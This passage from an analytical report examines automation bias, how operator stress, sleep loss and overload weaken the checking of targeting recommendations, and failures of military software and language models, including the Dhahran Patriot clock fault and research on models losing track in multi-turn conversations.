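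### Wrong answers from a chatbot

Skitka's aid could only issue short instructions, but Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested an assistant that explains its answers. They gave people seven reasoning puzzles, each with an obvious but wrong answer and a correct answer that takes some thought. Participants could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer on some puzzles and the obvious wrong one on others, always with a short rationale.

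In the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in a university laboratory, some with a chatbot they could consult. Those without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71.0% when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer incorrectly. They consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People with the chatbot were also more confident than those without it (77% against 65%), and receiving more wrong answers did not reliably reduce their confidence.

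The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give unaided, so some participants would have given them anyway. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

Shaw and Nave report that participants rejected 20.2% of the wrong answers and 7.3% of the correct ones. Applying signal detection theory to these pooled percentages gives a rough d′ of about 0.6, which suggests that people were poor at telling correct answers from wrong ones, as well as reluctant to object.

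In a second experiment with 485 people, about half had 30 seconds per puzzle. That is somewhat longer than the 20 seconds Israeli officers reportedly spent on each target proposed by Lavender, a target-ranking system. When people worked without the chatbot, the deadline lowered their accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. The deadline did not reliably change how often people followed wrong advice, which was 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without it.

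More worryingly, people followed correct advice 80.3% of the time without a time limit but only 67.4% of the time with one. Under the time limit, they rejected correct advice slightly more often than wrong advice, so on these figures they could not tell the two apart. This result is tentative because the difference in how the time limit affected right and wrong advice wasn't statistically significant, and some apparent rejections may have come from people who ran out of time.

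When Shaw and Nave pooled all their experiments, they found that a deadline tripled the odds that people would adopt a wrong answer rather than reject it and solve the puzzle. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 1.03 to 9.88. Under time pressure, people corrected only 6.2% of the wrong answers they consulted. Rejecting a bad recommendation takes little time, but working out what to do instead may take more than 30 seconds.

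A third experiment, with 450 people, had the most encouraging results. Half of the participants earned a small bonus for each correct answer and learned at once whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the other group, and fewer of its correct answers (7.8% against 12.4%). By the same rough calculation, d′ was 1.2 for this group and 0.3 for the other. The group with bonuses and feedback was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, since greater suspicion alone would have led them to reject more correct answers too. An analyst in a targeting cell rarely gets such feedback, because the facts about a target may not be known until weeks after the strike, if ever.

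These experiments provide little evidence about rare errors, because the chatbot was wrong about half of the time, far more often than any system an armed force would call usually right. They are still relevant here because people followed most of the chatbot's wrong answers despite this error rate.

### Is the problem too much trust?

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) treats automation bias as over-reliance, as policy papers often do. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that the term can misdescribe why people err with computer support, and so lead organisations to the wrong remedy. They note that organisations favour training and changes in procedure, which don't address every cause.

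Operators can underestimate an aid's reliability and still rely on it to monitor for them. The aid in Skitka's study announced 94% of events, but the students using it thought, on average, that it announced only 81%. They still missed two-fifths of the events it failed to announce. Students tended to make more errors if they believed that the aid improved their accuracy or felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges.

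Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran the largest test in a military setting. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, judged whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten aircraft. They had seven or ten seconds for each, and some or all of its features were obscured. In most rounds, they then saw a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn varied whether the recommendation was right and whether the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in training.

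Horowitz and Kahn's main result is that people's chance of switching their answer after AI advice varied with their background in AI, a combined score for knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance was 20% among people with the lowest scores, 25% in the middle of the range and 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that people who know a little about AI become overconfident in it, while those who know more learn its limits. The estimate at the top is uncertain because few people scored that high, and only 25 of 9,016 respondents answered both knowledge questions fully correctly.

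Switching is also an imperfect measure of automation bias, because someone who switches to a correct answer has used the advice well. The 20%, 25% and 16% rates combine good and bad advice, so a low rate can mean either sound judgement or stubbornness.

The practice results suggest that participants were stubborn. They identified 2.65 of five aircraft correctly on average, against 2.5 expected by chance, so they had little reason to prefer their own answers. Yet they switched in only 23% of the rounds with advice. If the recommendations were right about half of the time, as the design implies, they would have differed from the participant's answer in about half of the rounds. In that case, participants kept their own answer in more than half of the disagreements. Telling them the AI had been extensively tested raised switching by less than two percentage points.

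Earlier research also found distrust of algorithms. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed in 2015 that people often stop using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, and other work cited by Horowitz and Kahn found the same distrust of systems that are normally very reliable. Frequent false alarms also teach people to ignore a warning system. But Logg, Minson and Moore found in 2019 that people often preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's in structured tasks. The professionals in their study, who made forecasts regularly, relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

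Expertise therefore has mixed effects. People who are confident in their own ability can reject good advice, and experienced officers are presumably more confident than students. But Dratsch and colleagues found in 2023 that wrong suggestions from a decision aid made radiologists of every experience level less accurate at reading mammograms, and in one study of pilots, the experienced ones were more prone to omission errors. An expert may be quick to dismiss a recommendation that looks wrong but no better than a novice at noticing that one is missing.

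Little is known about this balance among military operators. Skitka tested students, and Horowitz and Kahn tested the general public. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair stand-in for soldiers because identifying aircraft with an aid is work for fairly junior personnel, and nothing suggests that soldiers would do it differently. That is doubtful for operators who have spent months learning how one system fails. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how many planted AI errors serving operators catch.

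Telling operators to trust the software less would be a crude response. If the analyst with the better software responded by returning to the old cut-off of 1.69, the analyst would catch about nine more errors in every 1,000 labels but also reject about 43 more correct labels, some of them on real launchers. To catch more errors without losing those launchers, the analyst needs better evidence about each label or more time to examine it.

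## What do combat stress, lost sleep and overload add?

An analyst who checks labels well in normal conditions may have to do the same work under attack, after a night without sleep, or with more labels arriving than anyone can examine. These conditions often occur together in war, but they impair checking in different ways. Acute stress changes what a person attends to. Lost sleep causes brief lapses in attention, whatever the person is looking at. Overload leaves too little time for each check, even for someone calm and rested.

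### Stress and the edges of the screen

Acute stress, the body's short-term reaction to a threat, includes a rise in the hormone cortisol. *The influence of acute stress on attention mechanisms and its electrophysiological correlates* (Sänger, Bechtold and colleagues, 2014) describes attention as a competition. Everything in view produces activity in the brain's sensory areas, and the frontal areas tip the competition towards whatever the person is trying to do. Researchers think cortisol weakens this frontal control. A fast, flashing track could then draw an operator's attention because it is conspicuous, even if the operator's job is to identify a slower track at the edge of the screen.

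This account could reconcile two findings that seem to conflict, because if frontal control weakens, attention can be narrow and still be directed at the wrong thing. *Effect of Acute Psychological Stress on Speed Perception* cites research in which people's range of attention shrank under stress, which should protect them from distraction. But Shields and colleagues, who pooled many experiments on acute stress, found that stressed people were worse at attending selectively and ignoring irrelevant information.

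*The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Dang, 2017) summarises the same pooled results, which also show poorer working memory and less mental flexibility under stress. An operator who takes an urgent call under fire may therefore have more trouble resuming the interrupted task.

Researchers still argue over these results. Dang objects that Shields and colleagues put several tests in the wrong categories, which could make the averages misleading. Shields (2017) replies in *Response* that the categories came from earlier research and that Dang's alternative has little support. In *Flexible processing of distractor stimuli under stress*, the stress procedure raised participants' anxiety, blood pressure and cortisol, but the experimenters found no change in how participants handled distracting signals. Stress seems to disrupt attention in some tasks but not others, and nobody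 can reliably predict which. In a review for NASA, Staal (2004) found that no earlier review had adequately explained how people process information under stress.

Stress may also affect how people choose. *Balancing Automatic-Controlled Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States* cites two explanations from a pooled analysis of decisions under uncertainty. Stressed people may give more weight to an immediate reward than to a possible loss, or they may decide unsystematically, without considering all the options. In the second case, a commander might choose the top weapon on Maven's ranked list without looking at the next one.

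### Sleep loss and lapses

Researchers usually study lost sleep with the psychomotor vigilance test. For ten minutes, a signal appears at random intervals of 2 to 10 seconds, and the person presses a button as soon as they notice it. A response slower than half a second counts as a lapse.

*Sleep deprivation and vigilant attention* reviews two decades of attention tests. People who have lost sleep respond more slowly overall, lapse more often and press the button when they shouldn't. Their performance declines faster within each session and depends on both the time of day and how long they have been awake.

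*A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables* (Lim and Dinges, 2010) pooled 70 articles on healthy adults who went without sleep for up to 48 hours. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, where negative values mean worse performance.

| Kind of task | Accuracy | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple attention | −0.76 (lapses) | −0.73 |
| Working memory | −0.56 | −0.52 |
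| Complex attention | −0.48 | −0.31 |
| Short-term recall | −0.38 | not measured |
| Processing speed | −0.25 (not significant) | −0.30 |
| Reasoning | −0.13 (not significant) | not measured |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of −0.76 means that the average sleepless person did worse than about 78% of rested people. For reasoning, the figure is 55%, close to the 50% that would mean no effect. But Lim and Dinges had few studies of reasoning, and individual results ranged from a slight improvement to a loss of more than one standard deviation. They also left out studies of decision-making, because the measures differed too much to combine.

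One explanation for the pattern is that an absorbing problem holds a tired person's attention, whereas a dull task takes effort that the person can no longer sustain. A sleepless analyst might then interpret one strange image quite well and still miss something obvious in the two-hundredth yellow box. A competing theory is that lost sleep directly impairs the frontal areas of the brain, which would weaken planning and self-control even in absorbing work.

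The frontal areas appear in explanations of both stress and sleep loss, but the two conditions affect attention differently. A frightened operator is wide awake but may attend to the wrong thing, while a sleepless operator can look at the right track and briefly fail to register it. Yang (2025), in *Attentional failures after sleep deprivation*, reports that such failures coincide with changes in brain activity, a narrowing of the pupils and pulses in the fluid around the brain, even though the person is awake. This suggests that lapses are partly physical and that willpower can't reliably prevent them. A rest break helps someone who has watched a screen for too long, but someone who has lost sleep can recover only by sleeping.

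Averages also hide large differences between people. *Acute sleep deprivation disrupts emotion, cognition, inflammation, and cortisol* reports a small experiment in which mean reaction time rose from 286 to 316 milliseconds after sleep deprivation, while the number of lapses hardly changed. The spread of reaction times between participants more than doubled, so some people probably slowed a great deal and others very little. Operators may not know which group they belong to. Over several days of short nights, lapses keep increasing while people's ratings of their sleepiness stop rising.

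### Soldiers in the field

In 2005, Lieberman and colleagues reported on 31 male US Army officers from an elite unit who went through a 53-hour combat exercise in the heat. The officers slept three hours in total and lost 4.1 kilograms each, mostly water. Their vigilance, reaction time, attention, memory and reasoning all worsened significantly on computerised tests. *Military tactical adaptive decision making during simulated military operational stress* describes the change in reaction time as a 20% decrease. The officers presumably slowed, since Lieberman's group found impairment and a decrease would mean faster responses.

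Lost sleep alone had no reliable effect on reasoning in Lim and Dinges's figures, so something else in the exercise probably contributed. Heat, thirst and exertion are possible causes. Hunger is a less likely one for people who work sitting down, because *Energy Deficiency in Soldiers* reports that two days of underfeeding impaired thinking during physical exercise but not at rest. *Understanding stressors in combination* cites survival training in which lack of sleep impaired thinking more than lack of food.

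Acute stress may not have been the main cause either. The officers' cortisol was highest before the exercise began, when their thinking was still good. Cortisol is only one sign of stress, though, and an exercise that combines hardships can't show how much each one contributes.

Other exercises have the same difficulty. *Military tactical adaptive decision making* also cites a study in which vigilance fell by 37% after 72 hours of US Navy SEAL training. *Ad libitum caffeine consumption, cognitive performance, and sleep in special forces soldiers* describes a 96-hour Israeli exercise in which soldiers took tests at the start, after 50 hours and at the end, and could have as much caffeine as they liked. Free access to caffeine makes the exercise more realistic but the effect of lost sleep harder to isolate.

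All of these studies tested fighting troops. Watchstanders and drone crews usually sit indoors with food and water nearby, so lost sleep is the stress most likely to affect them. Fatigue was a concern aboard USS Gettysburg, the cruiser that shot down a US Navy jet in 2024. According to a declassified US military document on GulfLINK (1996), the Pentagon's archive on the 1991 Gulf War, commanders and their staffs are especially likely to miss sleep in continuous operations, and sleep loss harms decision-making before physical performance. A commander who looks fit for duty may therefore already be making worse decisions.

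### Does some stress help?

Stress improves some kinds of performance. Shields and colleagues found that people under stress were better at holding back a response, whereas sleepless people tend to respond when they shouldn't. In *Effect of Acute Psychological Stress on Speed Perception*, people who judged how dots of light were moving reacted faster under stress. Restraint would help a Patriot operator who has to approve each launch, but it could be disastrous if the launch goes ahead unless the operator vetoes it.

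People often explain such benefits with the Yerkes-Dodson law, named after two researchers who published their work in 1908. It describes an inverted-U curve, with performance best at moderate arousal and worse on either side. Hancock and Ganey (2003), in *From the Inverted-U to the Extended-U*, point out that Yerkes and Dodson studied animals learning under compulsion, which has little to do with people working under stress. They also reject the idea that a single quantity called arousal explains the effects. An operator who is both frightened and short of sleep, for example, is hard to place on such a scale. Corbett (2015), in *From law to folklore*, finds no factual basis for the law and warns that managers still use it to justify keeping employees under stress.

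The curve would predict little even if its shape were right, because nobody can locate the peak in advance. Any drop in performance can be explained afterwards by saying that the person had passed the peak. Cummings and colleagues apply the curve to workload and present the Tomahawk experiment as an example, but the drop in performance at 16 missiles shows only an upper limit. It doesn't show that too few missiles would also be a problem. They also write that the limit is hard to predict, because it depends on the task, the automation, the pace, and the operator's training and experience.

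Studies of stress at work more often find that performance simply falls as stress rises. Few included people under very little stress, so they could have missed an improvement at low stress levels. Hancock and Ganey prefer an "extended U", in which people adapt and keep performance steady over a wide range of stress before it collapses. If they are right, a supervisor may see little warning before an operator fails.

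### Overload as a queue

Arithmetic gives a more definite prediction about overload. Suppose an analyst reviews recommendations one at a time and takes 2 minutes on average, which makes 30 an hour. Let *a* be the number of recommendations that arrive each hour and *c* the number the analyst can review. In the simplest model with random arrivals, the mean wait before a review begins, in hours, is

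W = a / [c(c − a)]

The last column of the table assumes that interruptions take a tenth of the analyst's time, which cuts capacity to 27 an hour.

| Arrivals per hour | Mean wait, no interruptions | Mean wait, with interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 20 | 4 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 24 | 8 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 27 | 18 minutes | grows without limit |
| 29 | 58 minutes | grows without limit |

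Going from 15 to 27 arrivals an hour less than doubles the work but makes the wait nine times as long. At 27 an hour, the uninterrupted analyst can complete only three more reviews an hour than arrive. The analyst needs that margin to clear any backlog that builds up by chance, because idle time in a quiet spell can't be saved for a busy one.

Interruptions remove the margin at 27 recommendations an hour, so the queue has no stable length, although it grows slowly. If the analyst starts with nothing waiting, an average of about 16 recommendations will be waiting or under review after eight hours, compared with about 8 for an uninterrupted analyst.

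In the model, recommendations arrive independently at a steady average rate, and review times vary widely, with half under 84 seconds and one in twenty over 6 minutes. The model's analyst takes recommendations in order, never speeds up and never drops one. If every review took exactly 2 minutes, the uninterrupted wait at 27 recommendations an hour would fall to 9 minutes. Bursts of arrivals would lengthen the wait, and Cummings and colleagues describe military operations as long periods of inactivity broken by intense action.

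Treating interruptions as a steady 10% loss is also optimistic. A six-minute call stops all reviews while it lasts, and the analyst then needs more time to return to the old task.

Lost sleep could also cut capacity. If it increased review time by 10%, similar to the rise in reaction time in the small sleep experiment, capacity would again fall to about 27 an hour. It is unknown whether a two-minute judgement slows in the same proportion as a button press. *Meta-analysis of the relationship between total sleep deprivation and performance* (Koslowsky and Babkoff, 1992) found that sleep loss was more strongly linked to poor performance when the work set the pace than when people set their own. It also found a stronger link with speed than with accuracy, although Lim and Dinges later found no such difference. A tired analyst may stay fairly accurate by slowing down, but a growing queue leaves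 no time for that.

In air defence, the time to veto a recommendation can run out while the operator is checking others. Suppose three recommendations appear at once on a Patriot console in automatic mode and each takes 6 seconds to check. The operator finishes the third check after 18 seconds, about 3 seconds too late to veto that launch. The queue stays short because the system fires when the time to veto runs out.

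### What people do instead of letting the queue grow

An analyst with a growing queue can shorten the checks, skip some recommendations or approve several together. Signal detection theory gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy is lost when checks are shortened. The rested analyst from the earlier example catches 62% of wrong labels when one label in five is wrong. If reaching that rate takes the full 2 minutes, each second of checking adds the same amount of independent evidence, and the cut-off for objecting stays the same, then sensitivity (d′) rises with the square root of the checking time.

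The uninterrupted analyst would have to cut the average check to 80 seconds to bring the mean wait back to 2 minutes at 27 arrivals an hour. The analyst could instead give 15 labels an hour the full 2 minutes and approve the other 12 without looking at them. An analyst who approves in batches might spend 4 minutes on ten labels.

| Response at 27 labels an hour | Time per label | Wrong labels caught |
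|---|---|---|
| Full checks, with an 18-minute wait | 2 minutes | 62% |
| Shorter checks | 80 seconds | 48% |
| Some full checks, the rest approved unseen | 2 minutes or none | 34% |
| Batches of ten | 24 seconds | 21% |

The ranking depends on the assumptions. If the original image takes a minute to open, an analyst in a hurry may stop opening it, and shorter checks would be far less effective than the table indicates. An analyst who can tell which labels look doubtful would lose less by skipping the others. If skipped labels count as rejected, no wrong label is accepted unchecked, but real launchers are missed. When the labels in a batch share a source, one outdated database entry could also put the same error in all ten.

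Overloaded people can also stop considering alternatives. Cummings and colleagues describe the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators faced hundreds of alarms in a short time. The operators concentrated on several wrong explanations and ignored information that didn't fit.

Shortening, skipping or batching checks keeps the queue short. A commander who monitors only the number of recommendations waiting could therefore conclude that the analysts are keeping up when they have stopped checking properly.

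### What researchers cannot reproduce

*Military tactical adaptive decision making* explains that researchers study cognition in laboratories and exercises because operational security and ethics boards keep them from doing so during live operations. Researchers can deprive volunteers of sleep and raise their cortisol, but no ethics board would approve shooting at them or planting a wrong label that could lead to a real strike. The volunteers also know that the experiment will end and that nobody will die because of their answers.

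The laboratory figures for stress come from people who were anxious but safe, and the 37% fall in vigilance comes from a training course. Real danger might narrow attention further, or it might keep a tired operator awake. Nobody knows how large either effect is, so nobody can reliably adjust the figures for combat.

Lim and Dinges's sleep figures are also limited to at most 48 hours without sleep, whereas a crew at war may sleep badly for weeks. An earlier analysis they cite found that repeated short nights harmed thinking more than total sleep loss did, so their figures may understate the problem.

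The queueing figures are calculated from an assumed review time. Armed forces could replace that assumption with data, without putting anyone at risk, by recording when each recommendation arrives and how long the analyst spends on it.

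## What happens when the software itself is interrupted, overloaded or distracted?

An analyst can review every recommendation promptly and still be too late if the software that produced it was already running behind. Computers handle interruptions far better than people do. When a processor switches jobs, it saves the exact state of the first job and later continues from the same instruction. But aircraft keep moving and deadlines pass while the job waits, and the saved state doesn't include those changes.

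### Late, stale and missing data

Tracking software has to deliver each result by a deadline, and a correct result that arrives late may be useless. For example, a radar computer that has to update every track once a second, and needs 10 milliseconds for each, can keep 100 tracks current. If 120 objects appear, it can either update them in turn, so that each track is updated only every 1.2 seconds, or update the 100 most important tracks and skip the other 20. Skipping makes sense if the ranking is right, but a slow drone ranked as harmless could then go without updates for the whole raid, while the screen may still show all 120 symbols as usual.

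A badly timed interruption can also corrupt a record. If a program is interrupted after writing an aircraft's new latitude but before writing its new longitude, another program that reads the record then will get a position where the aircraft has never been. Programmers prevent this by locking a record while a program changes it. But the lock makes other programs wait, and if they wait too long, they miss their deadlines.

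A track goes stale when its updates stop. A launcher that drives off at 40 kilometres an hour, in any direction, could be anywhere in an area of 1.4 square kilometres after one minute and 560 square kilometres after 20 minutes. Some software fills the gap by moving the symbol at the track's last known speed and heading. This works for a few seconds with an airliner, but it hides the loss of updates, because a moving symbol looks more current than a frozen one. Data can also go stale even when every link works, as the target coordinates at Minab did.

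Silence from a system can mean that the link has dropped or that there is nothing to report. Many systems therefore send a regular message, and its absence can set off an alarm. An uncrewed vehicle also needs a rule for what to do without a link, and any rule can be wrong. A boat that stops may block a shipping lane, while one that carries on may be following an order that its commander is trying to cancel.

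Restarting the software clears many faults, but the system detects nothing while it restarts and may have to find every track again. The crew can see that it is down, however, and can switch to another radar or hold fire. If a failure leaves a plausible display, they have no reason to do either. Failed identification equipment, like that on USS Gettysburg, is more dangerous if the console shows "no reply" than if it shows "out of order", because a crew may take a missing reply as a sign of an enemy. Testers who cut a link on purpose (fault injection) therefore need to check both whether the software keeps running and what the screen shows afterwards.

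### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 Americans. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reported that the attack also wounded 97 people and that no Patriot missiles were fired. It relayed an account that Army investigators blamed a computer failure that had paralysed the system. According to *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, the computer was running but had the radar searching the wrong part of the sky, a fault that is harder to notice than a paralysed system.

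Patriot's radar first searched its whole beam. When it detected an object that might be a Scud, the software calculated where the object should appear next and marked out an area there, called the range gate. If the object appeared inside the gate, the system confirmed it as a Scud and tracked it. The software ignored anything outside the gate.

The prediction depended on the Scud's speed and on the time of the last detection. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, which the software multiplied by one tenth to get seconds. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the computer could only approximate it in 24 bits. GAO's figures imply that each tick lost about 0.000000095 seconds. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the clock was wrong by about a third of a second.

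A Scud travels several hundred metres in a third of a second. The table gives GAO's figures for the clock error and how far the gate moved off the target. The last column is a linear extrapolation from an Israeli measurement of a 20% shift after 8 hours.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the gate (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
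| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

Officials in the Army's Patriot Project Office told GAO that the system could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50% or more, which happened after about 20 hours. The battery protecting the air base had been running for more than 100 hours.

GAO's figures for the Scud's speed are not quite consistent. Its distances imply about 2,000 metres per second, but elsewhere the report gives 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,680 metres per second. At the lower speed, the gate would have shifted by about 575 metres after 100 hours, which is still far too much.

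The shift equals the Scud's speed multiplied by the whole accumulated clock error. If two clock readings are wrong by the same amount, the error disappears when the software subtracts one from the other. The software was therefore probably combining a time that carried the error with one that didn't, although GAO doesn't state this explicitly.

The Army learned of the problem on 11 February, two weeks before the attack, when the Israeli data reached the Patriot Project Office. Officials thought the Israeli experience was unusual, because they assumed that other users didn't run the system for eight hours at a time. Patriot's designers had expected it to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and to stay at one site for only a few hours. The office still wrote a correction and released it on 16 February. On 21 February it warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long, although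 it could have calculated the 20-hour limit from the Israeli data. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

In the meantime, the crew could have reset the clock by restarting the system every few hours. Each restart took 60 to 90 seconds, and a Scud covers 100 to 150 kilometres in that time, so restarting carried some risk. But a short, planned gap would have been much safer than a battery that could not track a Scud and gave no sign of the fault.

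US commanders had also declined to attach external data recorders because they feared the recorders would shut the system down. The Army learned of the shift from data that the Israelis collected with their recorders. Recorders on the US systems could also have exposed the shift, which was harder to notice than a shutdown.

Dhahran also shows why a reliability figure needs to state how long the system had been running. A four-hour test would have found almost nothing wrong. The crew could not have compensated for the fault by watching the screen more closely, because the evidence was how long the system had been on.

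### The boat that capsized its tug

On 23 June 2025, support boats were towing uncrewed US Navy boats out of Channel Islands Harbor in California for a test. One of the uncrewed boats suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered him, and he declined medical attention.

Public accounts differ on the cause. According to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a Navy spokesperson said that an "inadvertent command" had started the vessel's engine. The Navy didn't answer when the outlet asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent the command. That August, a Reuters investigation quoted an anonymous person with direct knowledge, who blamed both software failures and human error. The source said these included breakdowns in communication between the boat's onboard systems and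 the autonomy software, which came from another company.

The most detailed account is in *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. The blog post *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (Isegoria, 2026) reproduces the passage. Manson writes that a safety investigation traced the accident to an operator on the dock, who had mistakenly sent a message that disabled the lock on the boat's autonomy mode. The autonomy software had a rule to stay 80 metres from every other object, so the boat sped off while still tied to its tug. The captain had no way to take control. Manson adds that nobody knows why the boat then turned back towards him.

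A mistaken command delivered over the communication link is therefore the best-supported cause of the accident. At first, the software seems to have followed its rule in a situation the rule didn't fit. The design was also at fault, because one stray message could remove the lock. A communication breakdown could explain the otherwise unexplained turn, but only one anonymous source reports the breakdown, and no published investigation report confirms it.

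After the accident, engineers added a physical button to block such commands and made the boats display their mode prominently. Before that, people nearby probably could not tell an unlocked boat from a locked one until it moved.

The boats were unarmed prototypes, and the fault involved an operator, a lock and another company's software. Such faults are easy to miss when each part is tested alone. GAO's *Software Challenges in Mission-Critical DOD Systems* had already criticised defence programmes in December 1992 for not testing whole systems. Reuters reported that in another test a few weeks after the capsize, one uncrewed boat stalled and a second rammed it while officials were trying to fix a software glitch.

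### How a language model divides its attention

Unlike a radar computer, which can fall behind its input, a language model can have every relevant message available and still produce an answer that ignores one of them.

To produce each new piece of text, the model combines information from everything in its input. It gives each item a score for how relevant it is at that moment, then turns the scores into attention weights, which are shares that add up to one. For an item with score *s*,

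share = e^*s* / (sum of e^score over all items)

The shares must sum to one, so each added item reduces the others' shares. Suppose one item matters, say a message that friendly troops have entered the field, and it scores 5 higher than every distractor. With *N* distractors, its share is e⁵/(e⁵ + *N*), where e⁵ is about 148.

| Distractors | Share of the relevant item | Lead in score needed for a 60% share |
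|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 13% | 7.3 |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 9.6 |

Real models do much better than the middle column suggests. They repeat this step many times, in parallel and in successive layers, so a later step can use what an earlier one picked out. Training can widen the gap between the scores of relevant and irrelevant items, and the last column shows that this gap has to grow only slowly as the input gets longer. Most irrelevant text would also score far lower than the table assumes. Even an item with a small share can determine the answer if the contributions of the other items largely cancel out.

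One plausible but wrong item may therefore do more harm than a lot of irrelevant text. Suppose an old grid reference for the launcher scores the same as the current one, and both score 5 higher than each of 100 other items. Each reference then gets 37% of the attention weight, so the weights don't distinguish the current reference from the old one.

In 2023, one irrelevant sentence could cause models to get a school arithmetic problem wrong, and they often missed facts in the middle of a long input. Recent tests are more useful for judging today's models, and many of them measure how models handle material that is no longer relevant.

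### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Intelligence about a launcher rarely arrives all at once. An analyst may ask a model for an assessment, add the vehicle type five minutes later, and then mention the troops. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how models perform when information arrives this way. They took 600 complete instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving school maths problems, and split each into small pieces. A second model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. The researchers ran 15 models ten times on each instruction, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

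On average, models scored 39% lower when the instruction came in pieces than when it came complete. When Laban and colleagues put all the pieces into a single message, the models kept about 95% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The models' best runs scored only 16% lower, but the gap between their best and worst runs on the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points. An analyst who got one good answer from the system could therefore infer little about the next attempt.

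Laban and colleagues found that models often proposed a full solution too early, guessed at missing details and then relied on those guesses. Repeating all the information at the end of the conversation raised GPT-4o's score from 59% to 77%, but the model scored 91% when it received the same pieces in one message in a fresh conversation. The earlier exchange therefore seems to have lowered its score even after it had all the information.

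Those models are now old, but the problem has persisted. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted 414 of these tasks and tested eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. It also added messages that should make no difference. In one version, the user proposes a change and then rejects it, for example by asking for two bags instead of four and then deciding to keep four. The table shows the share of tasks each model completed correctly. The columns for the two newer models are calculated from the paper's results for each type of task.

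| How the task arrived | All eight models | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one message | 91.7% | 93.0% | 95.4% |
| In pieces | 55.4% | 63.0% | 61.1% |
| In pieces, with extra clarification | 51.0% | 60.9% | 54.1% |
| In pieces, with an accepted change | 49.9% | 59.7% | 62.1% |
| In pieces, with a rejected change | 47.4% | 53.9% | 58.2% |

Rejected changes did more harm on average than accepted ones, even though a model could have ignored them completely. Many of the new errors contained the rejected or replaced detail. In a targeting cell, the equivalent would be a staff officer who suggests different coordinates, withdraws the suggestion, and later finds those coordinates in the draft.

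The size of the loss is less certain. On the database tasks, five of the eight models scored between 42% and 43% when the instruction came in pieces, although they ranged from fairly small open models to Claude Sonnet 5. Such different models are unlikely to score so similarly by chance, so the way the tasks were split or scored may be limiting all of them. In coding, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Luna fell only from 96% to 93%.

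*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that models do worse in these conversations because users and models fail to establish what the user wants, not because the models lack the ability to do the tasks. It reports that a method aimed at this gap greatly reduces the loss in performance. If this is right, communicating requests better could solve much of the problem without a better model. But a commander who relies on a wrong draft faces the same risk whichever explanation is correct.

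*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that models were less accurate when a question came in pieces, even when they could search documents. Some systems lost accuracy as soon as the question was reworded as a series of clues, while others found the right evidence and then failed to use it. But at least one model kept nearly all of its accuracy, so not every language model has this weakness.

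*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) found a similar decline using questions that patients had actually asked. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on the next. This is weaker evidence, because follow-up questions may be harder than first ones. Laban's and Chen's groups avoided that problem by giving models the same task both ways.

### Stopping or correcting a model midway

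Many newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, so the situation can change while they work. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, interrupted models at set points between 10% and 90% of the way through their reasoning on maths and programming problems. They either forced the model to answer at once, asked it to hurry, or corrected a detail of the problem.

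Accuracy generally rose with the amount of reasoning a model had completed before it was forced to answer. But on hard problems, models interrupted early sometimes continued reasoning inside the answer, making it up to ten times longer than usual. Cutting a model off early therefore might not save an officer any time.

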